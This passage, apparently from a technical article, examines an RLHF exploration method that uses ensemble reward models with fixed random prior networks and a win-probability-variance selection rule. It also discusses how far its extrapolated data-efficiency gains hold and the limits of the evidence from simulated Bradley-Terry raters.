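and extended the curves until a million comparisons with exploration matched a billion without it. The offline curve thus reaches 5,000 times beyond its largest run. Under this formula, the number of offline comparisons that gives the same win rate grows as a power of the number with exploration. The two reported matches, 20,000 with 200,000 and a million with a billion, imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.5, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 70.

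The gain plausibly grows with the amount of data, because offline comparisons always come from the starting model and become less informative about how to improve the policy as it moves far beyond that model. But the size of the gain at a million comparisons depends on whether the fitted curves continue to hold.

### An ensemble in place of a posterior

The ensemble stands in for the posterior samples of PbTS, but as with other ensembles, its networks may all make similar predictions where there are no data. Asghari and colleagues reduce this risk by pairing each trained network with a fixed, randomly initialized one and adding their outputs. Training fits these sums to the comparisons, and where there are no data, the fixed networks keep the predictions different. The trained networks share a main network that their updates can't change, so the ensemble can miss uncertainty about how that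 network represents text. Among other improvements, they suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network.

Their selection rule also differs from Wu and Sun's, which uses disagreement about the reward difference rather than about the predicted chance of winning. Suppose half the ensemble gives one response a lead of 5 and the other half gives it a lead of 9. The predicted chances of winning are 99.3% and 99.99%, so a comparison would reveal little. If the halves instead predict leads of −1 and 1, the chances are 27% and 73%. The reward disagreement is twice as large in the first case, but the variance in the predicted chance of winning is about 5,000 times larger in the second. Their rule therefore avoids the lopsided comparisons that make κ large.

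No existing theorem covers the complete method. Its KL penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its recent parameters instead of the starting model, so the fixed limit of e^(1/β) in the greedy analysis doesn't apply. The method also chooses only among 16 responses from the current policy. If the best kind of response appears once in a million draws, the learner will almost certainly not see it, however well the ensemble represents uncertainty. The learner can reach such a response only if earlier improvements to the policy make it more common.

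The evidence also comes only from simulated raters that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which is the model the learner assumes. Asghari and colleagues used a judge larger than the trained model so that the judge's choices would be hard to imitate, but people may be inconsistent in ways that Bradley-Terry doesn't describe. They say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results, so another team would have to work out parts of the algorithm before it could check the tenfold gain.
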